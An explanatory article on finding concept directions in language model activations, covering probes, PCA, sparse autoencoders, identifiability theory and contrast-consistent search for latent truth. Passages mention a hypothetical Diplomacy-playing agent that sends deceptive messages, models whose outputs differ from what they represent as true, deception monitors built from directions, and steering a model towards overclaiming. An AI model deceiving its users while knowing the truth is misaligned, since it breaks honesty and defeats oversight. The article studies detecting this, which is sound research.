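# Finding concept directions in neural networks: unsupervised discovery and supervised probing

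## What is a concept direction, and how is one found?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A large language model first splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer then computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, and the next layer takes these lists as its input. An activation has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and several thousand in the larger models that researchers mostly study now. Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

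A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which activations vary with the presence of some concept, such as positive sentiment or truthfulness. Scoring a new text against a direction $v$ takes little computation. The score is the dot product $v \cdot a$, where $a$ is the text's activation, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score means the activation lies further along the direction.

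Since there is an activation for every token at every layer, anyone looking for a direction has to decide where to read. Two choices of token are common, according to Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*: the last one, whose activation can carry information from the whole text before it, or the average over all the tokens of a response. For the layer, they try all of them and keep whichever does best on a small set of labelled examples. (This is already a use of labels, and an easy one to forget.)

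The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connect it both to measuring a concept and to intervening on it. The idea predates large language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so adding one fixed vector to a male word leads approximately to its female counterpart. The pattern was inconsistent, though. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

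Different people use the hypothesis to make stronger or weaker claims. If it means that networks represent every concept they use as a single line, it is false, and the standard counterexample is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days around a circle, in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions, because along any single line the scores rise through one half of the week and fall through the other, which mixes days from the two halves and loses the circular order. The paper counts a feature as needing more than one dimension if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together, and the circle meets this test. The paper still calls the circle linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a flat plane.

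The meaning of the stretches between the days is less clear. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle in equal steps and found that the model's later layers hardly responded near a weekday but responded sharply between two weekdays. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. So the model seems to have seven separate states in a plane rather than a continuous range of positions around the circle.

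There is plenty of evidence that some concepts have directions. But if the hypothesis means only that, it is hard to say what would refute it, as Lee and colleagues complain. Evidence for one concept in one layer of one model does not show that the same holds for another concept, layer or model. In practice, people look for a direction and test what they find.

### Four ways to compute a direction

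Sentiment is a good first example because people roughly agree on what it is. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short film reviews from a template, each with one adjective and one verb that were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). They recorded the activation at the adjective and used several methods to compute a sentiment direction from these activations. Here $P$ is the set of positive reviews, $N$ is the set of negative reviews, and $a_x$ is the activation at the adjective in review $x$.

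The difference of means is the simplest method. Average the activations of each group and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

This subtraction needs labeled examples from both groups. It is simple but still in use. For example, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses it to define its reference sentiment direction.

A linear probe needs the same data. It is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, that turns an activation into a probability that the concept is present:

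$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimize $-\sum_x \left[\,y_x \log p(x) + (1-y_x)\log(1-p(x))\,\right]$, where the label $y_x$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The direction is $w$ scaled to length one. Unlike the difference of means, the probe accounts for how the activations scatter around their averages, and can tilt away from directions in which the two groups overlap. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the technique to 2015 work that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Its general definition allows any classifier, but only a linear one yields a direction.

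Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It looks for the unit vector along which the activations, pooled from both groups, spread out most:

$$v = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max} \sum_{x} \big(v \cdot (a_x - \bar a)\big)^2$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of all the activations, and the solution is the first principal component. If the reviews differ mainly in sentiment, this vector will point along sentiment. It could point towards either positive or negative sentiment, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well.

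K-means with two clusters also takes the pooled, unlabelled activations. It picks two centres $c_1$ and $c_2$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \min\left(\|a_x - c_1\|^2,\; \|a_x - c_2\|^2\right)$$

and in practice gets there by assigning each activation to its nearer centre, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating. The direction is $c_1 - c_2$, so k-means amounts to a difference of means between groups that the algorithm made up for itself. Which cluster counts as positive is again arbitrary.

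The four methods found largely similar directions on the film reviews. Tigges and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for two random ones in a space this large. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means had a similarity of 0.99 with the probe's direction, 0.95 with PCA's and 0.83 with that of k-means. The directions also worked on ordinary web text. Among the tokens with the most extreme scores, the probe's direction matched GPT-4's labels of positive or negative 89% of the time, compared with 81% for PCA, 80% for the difference of means and 78% for k-means.

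Methods without labels performed strongly here, in large part because every review came from one template. Once the adjective and verb had been drawn, the activations could vary in little except sentiment. Real data vary in other ways too, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe the risk this creates for each method. PCA keeps only the largest axis of variation, so if the length or formatting of a program varies more than its correctness, PCA discards the axis that carries the correctness signal. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so unwanted differences get mixed into the same vector as the wanted one.

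### How much supervision is there?

The film reviews suggest that the usual division of these methods into supervised (with labels) and unsupervised (without) is too coarse, because a person can put knowledge of the concept into the data without labelling anything. One common way to do this is with a contrast pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the respect under study, such as the same question ending in "Yes" and in "No". The table instead sorts the methods by where a person's knowledge enters. It includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on contrast pairs without using the correct answers, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations.

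| Where labels enter | Methods | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| On every example | Logistic probe; difference of means | Labelled examples with and without the concept |
| Built into the data | Difference of means or PCA on contrast pairs; CCS | Pairs of inputs that differ in the concept |
| Afterwards, to name a direction or fix its sign | PCA or k-means on pooled examples; SAE | Unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones |
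| Nowhere | PCA, k-means or SAE, with the directions left unnamed | Unlabelled examples |

PCA on contrast pairs causes the most confusion. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Representation Engineering* and call it unsupervised. To find a direction for honesty, for instance, they run the same text through a model twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. They then subtract one activation from the other and apply PCA to the differences.

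It helps to follow the arithmetic. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, and split it into the average difference $m$ and a remainder $e_i$. The average $m$ is exactly the difference of means. PCA begins by subtracting the average of its data, which would delete $m$, so Zou and colleagues first flip the sign of every other difference; *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives a variant that flips signs at random. The average is now close to zero, and PCA takes its answer from the matrix

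$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = m m^{\top} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

When the contrast is clean, meaning that $m$ is large compared with the scatter of the remainders, the first principal component of this matrix points very nearly along $m$. PCA on pairs then returns the difference of means without its sign. Flipping erased the sign, so restoring it takes labelled examples. The person who chose the contrast supplied the same information as a label on every example.

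Zou and colleagues are more justified in calling their method unsupervised when they pair unlabelled examples at random, as they often do for concepts. Even then, the prompt names the concept ("Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer"), and in one experiment they used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. Papers also disagree about which methods count as unsupervised. Zou and colleagues count the difference of means as supervised, while *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* lists it, along with PCA on pairs, under "unsupervised probes", although both methods need positive and negative examples.

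Generating data with built-in labels has also become very cheap. In the method of Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), a person writes one sentence describing a concept and its opposite, and language models then write a thousand stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres, for about half a dollar per concept. *From Stories to Features* applies this method to 1,036 pairs of concepts and takes the difference of means for each. It assigns a direction to each pair rather than to a single word, because honesty contrasted with deception may not give the same vector as honesty contrasted with tact.

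### Scoring a direction, and what it is for

The usual measure of how well a direction detects its concept is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a sentiment direction gives three positive reviews scores of 9, 7 and 4, and two negative reviews scores of 6 and 1. The positive review scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reversing the direction's sign would lower its AUROC to 0.17, which is why fixing the sign matters. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "present" and "absent", which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but anyone who puts a detector to use still has to choose a cut-off.

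A direction can reach a high AUROC before there are enough examples to estimate it reliably, because many different directions can separate the same examples. With only eight stories per side, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues reached a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, each computed from its own eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9, and vectors computed from two halves of the full set pointed in almost the same direction.

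The instability may not matter much if a direction is only used to detect a concept, for example in a monitor for deception or harmful requests. But people also use directions to change a model's behaviour, by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. This is called steering. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards overclaiming and asked why anyone should choose it over its rivals, and the model described itself as "the ultimate genius". Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works well for either detection or steering may work badly for the other. Some researchers therefore distinguish the read direction, which best detects a concept, from the write direction, along which the concept changes the activation.

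The remaining aim is to learn which concepts a model has. A labelled dataset is of little help here. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, probing finds only concepts that somebody was already looking for and could define well enough to label. They make nearly the same criticism of CCS, which uses no correct answers but still needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles without having to propose one beforehand, by grouping similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and inspecting the groups.

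A linear probe can miss a direction when its labels differ slightly from the concept the model represents, as a well-known experiment on the board game Othello shows. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small Othello model to tell which squares held black stones and which held white. Lee and colleagues recount that accuracy was only 62 to 75%, which could have suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

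Without labels, a search can find a direction for the wrong feature. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did markedly worse than average because the randomly sampled examples shared a superficial feature, which the first principal component captured. The unlabelled activations alone give no way to tell that such a direction is wrong. Labels specify the intended concept, but they limit the search to concepts that somebody has already thought of.

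## Can unlabelled activations determine the concepts at all?

When PCA finds the wrong feature, a better algorithm may find the right one, or the activations may not contain enough information for any algorithm to succeed. Treating the search for concepts as inference about hidden causes helps to tell these cases apart.

Suppose that every activation $z$ is a weighted sum of concept directions:

$$z = Gc$$

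Column $j$ of the matrix $G$ is the direction of concept $j$, and the entry $c_j$ is how strongly that concept is present in the input. A researcher sees many activations $z$ but neither $G$ nor $c$, and wants to work out both.

Activations can at best determine the concepts up to order and scale, because doubling a column of $G$ and halving the matching strength leaves every activation unchanged, as does listing the concepts in a different order. This ambiguity is harmless. Under a given set of assumptions, the concepts are identifiable if every model that meets the assumptions and produces the same distribution of activations has the same concepts, apart from order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) stress in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that identifiability always depends on which models are considered, so the same concepts can be identifiable within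 a narrow class of models but not within a wider one.

### Gaussian concepts and the rotation problem

Let the concept strengths be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Then $z$ is normal too, with mean zero and covariance $GG^\top$, and these two quantities describe its distribution completely. Now replace $G$ by $GR$, where $R$ is any rotation. Since $RR^\top = I$,

$$(GR)(GR)^\top = G\,RR^\top G^\top = GG^\top$$

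The columns of $GR$ point in different directions from those of $G$, but the covariance is the same, so the distribution of the activations is too. More data gives a better estimate of $GG^\top$ but doesn't help distinguish $G$ from $GR$.

In two dimensions, let "large" point along $(1,0)$ and "white" along $(0,1)$. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. On the original reading, the activation $(1,1)$ has one unit of "large" and one of "white". On the rotated reading, it has $\sqrt2$ units of a single concept, something like "large and white", and none of the other, "white rather than large". The rotated strengths, $(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(c_2-c_1)/\sqrt2$, are independent and standard normal, like $c_1$ and $c_2$, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of activations.

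When the cloud is longer in one direction, PCA can find the correct axes, but only by assuming that the network's concept directions are perpendicular, which the data cannot confirm. For example, if the directions are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the covariance matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and PCA returns the correct axes. But the rotated columns, roughly $(1.41, 0.71)$ and $(-1.41, 0.71)$, give exactly the same covariance. PCA excludes them only because they are not perpendicular.

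### What sparsity and independence add

Now suppose that each concept is active in only 10% of activations, independently of the other. Out of 10,000 activations, about 8,100 contain neither concept and are at zero, 900 contain only "large" and lie on a line along its direction, 900 contain only "white" and lie on a line along its direction, and 100 contain both and lie elsewhere. The two lines reveal the columns of $G$, whether or not they are perpendicular.

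For two perpendicular concepts of equal variance, the variance of the data is still the same in every direction, as in the Gaussian case, so PCA can't identify the concept directions. The information is in the shape of the cloud. Rotating the concept directions by 45 degrees no longer gives an equally good explanation, because a point on the "large" line would need both rotated concepts at once, in equal and opposite amounts. The rotated concepts would therefore be neither sparse nor independent.

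Independent component analysis (ICA) shows that independence can be enough without sparsity. It assumes that the concepts are independent, that the map $G$ is linear and loses no information (which rules out having more concepts than dimensions), and that at most one concept is Gaussian. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the concepts are then identifiable up to order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar retell the proof in two steps, with the variance of every concept fixed at one. First, if a matrix $T$ turns one set of independent concepts into another, the new covariance is $TT^\top$, which must equal the identity, so $T$ can only be a rotation or a reflection. If the concepts were all Gaussian, they would stay independent under any rotation, so $T$ couldn't be narrowed down further. The second step uses a theorem of Darmois, which says that if two weighted sums of independent variables are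 themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Any rotation that mixes non-Gaussian concepts therefore makes them dependent, so $T$ can only reorder the concepts and flip their signs.

For example, suppose two concepts each take the value $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so that the activations are the four corners of a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, exactly one coordinate of each corner is zero, so each coordinate carries information about the other.

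People who train sparse autoencoders usually assume that there are many more concepts than an activation has entries, a case ICA does not cover. Sparse dictionary learning handles it by limiting how many concepts can be active at once. If the limit is $s$, any $2s$ columns of $G$ must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (This is usually stated as a requirement that the "spark" of $G$, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, exceeds $2s$.) The condition guarantees that two different sets of strengths, each with at most $s$ concepts active, cannot give the same activation. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2s$ columns that adds up to zero, which the condition forbids.

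For example, a third concept might lie at $(1,1)$ in the plane of "large" and "white". Any two of the three directions are linearly independent but all three together are not, so the condition holds for $s=1$. If only one concept can be active at a time, the activations lie on three distinct lines, and the active concept is unambiguous. If two can be active, the activation $(1,1)$ might contain the third concept alone or the other two together.

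So far, this shows only that the strengths are unique once $G$ is known. Squires and Ravikumar adapt a 2006 theorem by Aharon and colleagues to show that the dictionary is also unique, up to order and scale. Any alternative dictionary would have to express every combination of at most $s$ concepts using at most $s$ of its own directions, and only a reordered or rescaled copy of the original can do that. The argument requires every such combination to occur with positive probability. With 1,000 concepts and 10 active at a time, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, so no real dataset could contain them all.

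Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce the condition on $2s$ columns during training, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it afterwards. An exact check is computationally intractable for large dictionaries, but some lower bounds on the spark are easy to compute. A standard bound is $1 + 1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions. This bound is often too weak to help. If even one pair of directions has a similarity of 0.5, the bound is at most 3, which can guarantee uniqueness only when one concept is active at a time. Even a dictionary that passes the check is unique only among dictionaries that also meet the condition.

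### If the map is not linear

All of these results assume that $z = Gc$. Without a linear map, independence is not enough to determine the concepts, even if they are not Gaussian. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this. Its motivating example is images generated from hidden factors such as an object's colour and position. In the paper, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one entry.

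Their theorem states that, for any two or more independent factors $c$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(c)$ has exactly the same distribution as $c$, while every entry of $f(c)$ depends on every entry of $c$. One can then describe the same images as coming from $c$ or from $f(c)$. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors is entangled with respect to the other. Because the images have the same distribution either way, even an unlimited supply of them would not be enough to tell which set of factors produced them.

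One such $f$ converts each factor into a standard normal variable through its cumulative distribution function, applies a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, and converts back. The rotation leaves the normal distribution unchanged, so the output has the same distribution as the original factors. This is the Gaussian example with a nonlinear conversion before and after the rotation. It does not contradict Comon's theorem, because ICA allows only linear maps and so excludes these conversions.

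The theorem applies to arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues note that a method could exploit structure in real data, provided that the data have the assumed structure and the method favours the right solutions. The linear representation hypothesis and sparsity are both assumptions of this kind. If activations are only roughly linear in the concepts, the guarantees for ICA and dictionary learning no longer strictly apply.

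Experiments give a separate reason for caution. For *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it) with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the results. The random seed and the training settings mattered more. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset beat picking a model at random only 59.3% of the time, and quantities measurable without labels were nearly uncorrelated with how disentangled a model was. The researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without supervision. These were nonlinear networks trained on simple images, so the figures are weak evidence about linear directions in a language model.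 But anyone who trains several dictionaries on the same activations without labels has the same problem of choosing between them.

### A little outside information

Many later results keep the map nonlinear and instead require extra information about the data. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), this information is several datasets, or environments. One is unfiltered, and each of the others contains examples selected, with some noise, for particular values of one or more concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. Typically, $n+2$ datasets are enough to recover $n$ concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift.

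It is worth seeing why, because the result does not require the concepts to be independent. Let $u$ be the hidden representation of an example, $p(u)$ its density in the unfiltered data, and $w \cdot u$ the strength of one concept. Selecting for the value $b$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies the density by a bell curve centred on $b$. Comparing the filtered density $p_b$ with the original gives

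$$\ln p_b(u) - \ln p(u) = -\frac{(b - w\cdot u)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The difference does not contain $p(u)$, so it doesn't matter how the concepts correlate in the unfiltered data. The difference is quadratic in the one quantity of interest, and with enough varied filters the resulting equations have only one solution (up to the usual ambiguities). The analyst doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used. But for every two concepts, at least one dataset must be filtered for the first and not the second, and at least one for the second and not the first.

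Most earlier guarantees in causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover the causal variables behind data, need about as many environments as there are hidden dimensions. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional hidden space, that would mean around 1,000 datasets. The approach of Rajendran and colleagues needs only seven because it leaves the other 995 dimensions unidentified. They tested it on synthetic data with two to four concepts in at most eight hidden dimensions, and the recovered concept strengths had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. These results are encouraging, but the tests were far smaller in scale than a language model.

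Class labels can do a similar job. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, compare classes that share some concepts and not others. Sharks and turtles both go with "ocean", but only turtles go with "shell", so comparing them can separate "shell" from the concepts that belong to sharks. They do not assume a linear map or a particular kind of distribution. If some classes are too similar to separate all the concepts, the guarantee still holds for the concepts that can be separated. The main drawback is the assumption that concepts are independent within a class. They give the example of "wings" and "feathers", which go together in general but become independent once we know that the animal is a bird. That seems fine for wings and feathers, but it is harder to accept for wingspan and body weight, which are still correlated among birds.

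In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) use labels for prediction tasks, a set-up closer to reading the activations of a trained network. They assume that the labels depend linearly on hidden variables that are independent and not Gaussian. If there are as many tasks as hidden variables, and the tasks are not redundant, then a network that predicts all the labels optimally, and whose internal representation has independent entries, recovers the variables up to order and scale. In practice, they first train the network on the tasks, which leaves a linear mixture of the variables in its representation, and then separate that mixture with linear ICA. They also prove a result for a single task, under much stronger assumptions.

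When Rajendran and colleagues apply their theory to language models, they assume that the activations are already linear in the concepts. Training a model to predict text could plausibly have a similar effect and produce this linearity, but none of these theorems proves that it does for an actual language model.

### Two explanations of the same data

The same argument for identifiability covers both ICA and dictionary learning. In the framework of Squires and Ravikumar, a model has two parts: a distribution over concepts, and a rule that turns concepts into activations, possibly with noise. Together they determine a concept extractor, which gives the probability of each concept given an activation. Under some technical conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if the only changes of concepts that keep both the distribution and the rule within the model's assumptions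 are reordering and rescaling.

The framework is useful because it shows which assumption removes which ambiguity. In ICA, for example, a linear rule leaves the concepts ambiguous up to any invertible linear change. Assuming that the concepts are independent and have unit variance narrows these changes to rotations and reflections, and excluding Gaussian concepts then rules out the ones that mix concepts.

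Allowing noise in the rule creates an ambiguity that the rotation example doesn't have. Squires and Ravikumar illustrate it with data that contain only two activations, $u$ and $v$, each half the time. A noisy explanation and a noiseless one both fit these data. In the noisy explanation, concept $a$ is present in 75% of cases and produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ one third of the time, while concept $b$ is present in the other 25% and always produces $v$. The activation $u$ then occurs with probability $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$, which matches the data. In the noiseless explanation, concept $c$ always produces $u$, concept $d$ always produces $v$, and each is present half the time.

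Both explanations fit the activations perfectly, but they lead to different conclusions when we see $v$: $d is certainly present under the noiseless explanation, while under the noisy one the concept present is equally likely to be $a$ or $b$. Renaming the concepts can't make these conclusions the same. The activations alone therefore don't determine whether the variation is a property of the concepts or noise in how the network expresses them. The technical conditions exclude this pair of models, for instance by requiring every model under consideration to add the same Gaussian noise.

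### Do real concepts meet the conditions?

Concepts in text are correlated, and even a little correlation can mislead a method that rewards sparsity. Suppose "red" and "round" are each active in 10% of activations, but appear together in 8% because the text is mostly about apples. If they are equally strong when they appear together, 2% of activations lie on the "red" line, 2% on the "round" line and 8% on a line between them. A dictionary with only "red" and "round" needs 0.20 active entries per activation on average. Adding a third entry for "red and round" reduces this to 0.12 and rebuilds the activations just as well, so the sparser explanation includes an extra concept.

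Hierarchies of concepts cause a similar problem. The uniqueness theorem for dictionaries requires every combination of concepts to occur, but every Chihuahua is a dog, so "Chihuahua but not dog" never does. One dictionary could have an entry for "dog" and another for whatever distinguishes Chihuahuas from other dogs. A second dictionary could have one entry for "Chihuahua" and another for all other dogs. Both reproduce the activations exactly, and the second uses fewer active entries.

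Dense concepts, such as how formal a text is or how hard it is to read, are present to some degree in nearly every text, so they break the assumption that every concept is often absent. If two of them are independent and roughly Gaussian, the rotation problem comes back for that pair. ICA can still identify the non-Gaussian concepts, because by Darmois's theorem a rotation that keeps all the concepts independent can mix only Gaussian ones.

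The weekday circle poses a different problem, because there is no reason to prefer one pair of axes in its plane over another. It makes more sense to look for the plane than for two separate concept directions.

### From a unique answer to a useful one

Identifiability theorems assume that we know the exact distribution of the activations, as if from infinite data, and that some model in the chosen class fits it exactly. Neither is true in practice. Squires and Ravikumar acknowledge that it is still an open problem what happens when every model in the class is slightly wrong. Even if there is a unique best solution, training may not find it. An algorithm can stop at a worse solution, or its random seed can determine which of several nearly equal solutions it reaches, as often happens with sparse autoencoders. Contrast-consistent search also has non-uniqueness theorems, which concern its training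 objective rather than the amount of data.

Even if an algorithm recovered the one dictionary that fits, its directions would have no names, and the proofs do not guarantee that people have a word for each of them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, therefore compare the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders with directions learned from human labels. They test whether they can reproduce each labelled direction by adding a few dictionary directions with non-negative weights. They do not expect a perfect match, and they treat the labels as a partial reference rather than the truth, because labels reflect the choices and mistakes of the people who made them.

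A mismatch can also mean that the human concept was the wrong one to look for. In the Othello model, a perfect unsupervised method might well return "mine" and "yours". Someone who checked the result against labels for "black" and "white" would conclude that the method had failed.

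## Do label-free searches for truth find truth?

People label statements for a truth probe according to what they believe. If the labels contain a common misconception, the probe that fits them best will reproduce it. This matters most on questions that a model can answer more accurately than its labellers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) recruited five annotators for a task at which pretrained language models are far better than people. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test questions.

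A search without labels might avoid the problems of relying on human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a model may represent whether a statement is true even when its output is false, because truth is useful for many predictions. They imagined an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a game in which players have reasons to lie. The agent might send deceptive messages while its activations still distinguished them from honest ones. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) also hoped to recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge, which people could not label.

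A label-free search for truth needs a property that truth has and most other features lack. Burns and colleagues chose the way truth behaves under negation. If "yes" is the correct answer to a clear question, "no" is incorrect.

### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with yes/no questions without answers. Each question is turned into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One half of each pair is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both halves and records the activation at the last token of each.

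The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues averaged all the "Yes" activations and subtracted this average from each of them, then did the same separately for the "No" activations. Both groups now have an average of zero, so a probe can no longer tell them apart by their averages. (They also rescaled the activations, which matters less.)

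Next comes a linear probe on the normalised activations, whose output is meant as the probability that the text is true. Let $p^+$ be its output for the "Yes" half and $p^-$ its output for the "No" half. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. With this term alone, a probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss. The right-hand term measures confidence and is small only if at least one output is close to zero. The total loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9, and 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which required no labels.

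The trained probe answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and checking whether the result is above 0.5. This sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss can be the same whether the probe gets every answer right or every answer wrong. Burns and colleagues decided which group meant "yes" by trying both options on the test set and keeping the more accurate one. This uses one bit of label information and means that no probe can score below 50%.

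We could in principle use logic to tell which group contains the true statements. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them must be false, so the statement that both are true is also false. The group containing that combined statement is the "false" group. Burns and colleagues described this procedure but, for simplicity, used the test labels instead in their evaluation.

### What produced the original results?

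Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, classifying topics and answering questions about a passage. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a threshold set so that each answer came up half the time, gave 67.2%, and a supervised logistic regression gave 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the models and training on labels. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the one model in the set that generates text a token at a time like current chatbots.

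Burns and colleagues also tested CCS after putting a list of absurd answers before each question, such as 42 for the square root of a banana. The direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result attracted attention as apparent evidence that what a model represents as true can differ from what it outputs. However, a list of correct answers had a similar effect, which weakens that evidence. The absurd list may have hurt the model's outputs because it was unusual, rather than because it prompted the model to imitate falsehoods.

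A result in the same paper casts doubt on how much the consistency idea matters. PCA on the differences between the two normalised halves of each pair reached 70.1% accuracy, although PCA has no notion of probability or negation. Scott Emmons concluded from these numbers that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs rather than the CCS loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) recount in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their own experiments largely supported his conclusion, since CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

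A short calculation by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, makes the similarity less mysterious. Pick any direction, and let $u$ and $v$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" halves along it. Normalisation has made both averages zero, so the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv]$$

The squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA maximises this variance, so it favours nearly the same directions as CCS.

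*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of this accuracy comes from choosing the better sign on the test set. The rest is possible because the differences between the halves can vary mostly along one axis, and almost any direction has some component along that axis. Roger therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50% accuracy. CCS still beat the random probes, and one of the CCS researchers replied that the margin is not small, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors.

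Roger also found that adding "That's right!" after the answer, at the end of each text, made CCS much worse on the last layer of GPT-J, although logistic regression on the same activations still worked. CCS did better eight layers earlier. A plausible explanation is that GPT-J's last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next token, and after "That's right!" the next token no longer has much to do with the answer.

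### Any set of answers can have the same loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved in their first theorem that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by reproducing any yes/no labelling of the questions, such as whether each question has an even number of letters. Where the label is "yes", the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" half of the pair and 0 for the "No" half. Where the label is "no", it outputs the reverse. The two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. This result holds even if few features other than truth behave like truth under negation, as the consistency argument assumes.

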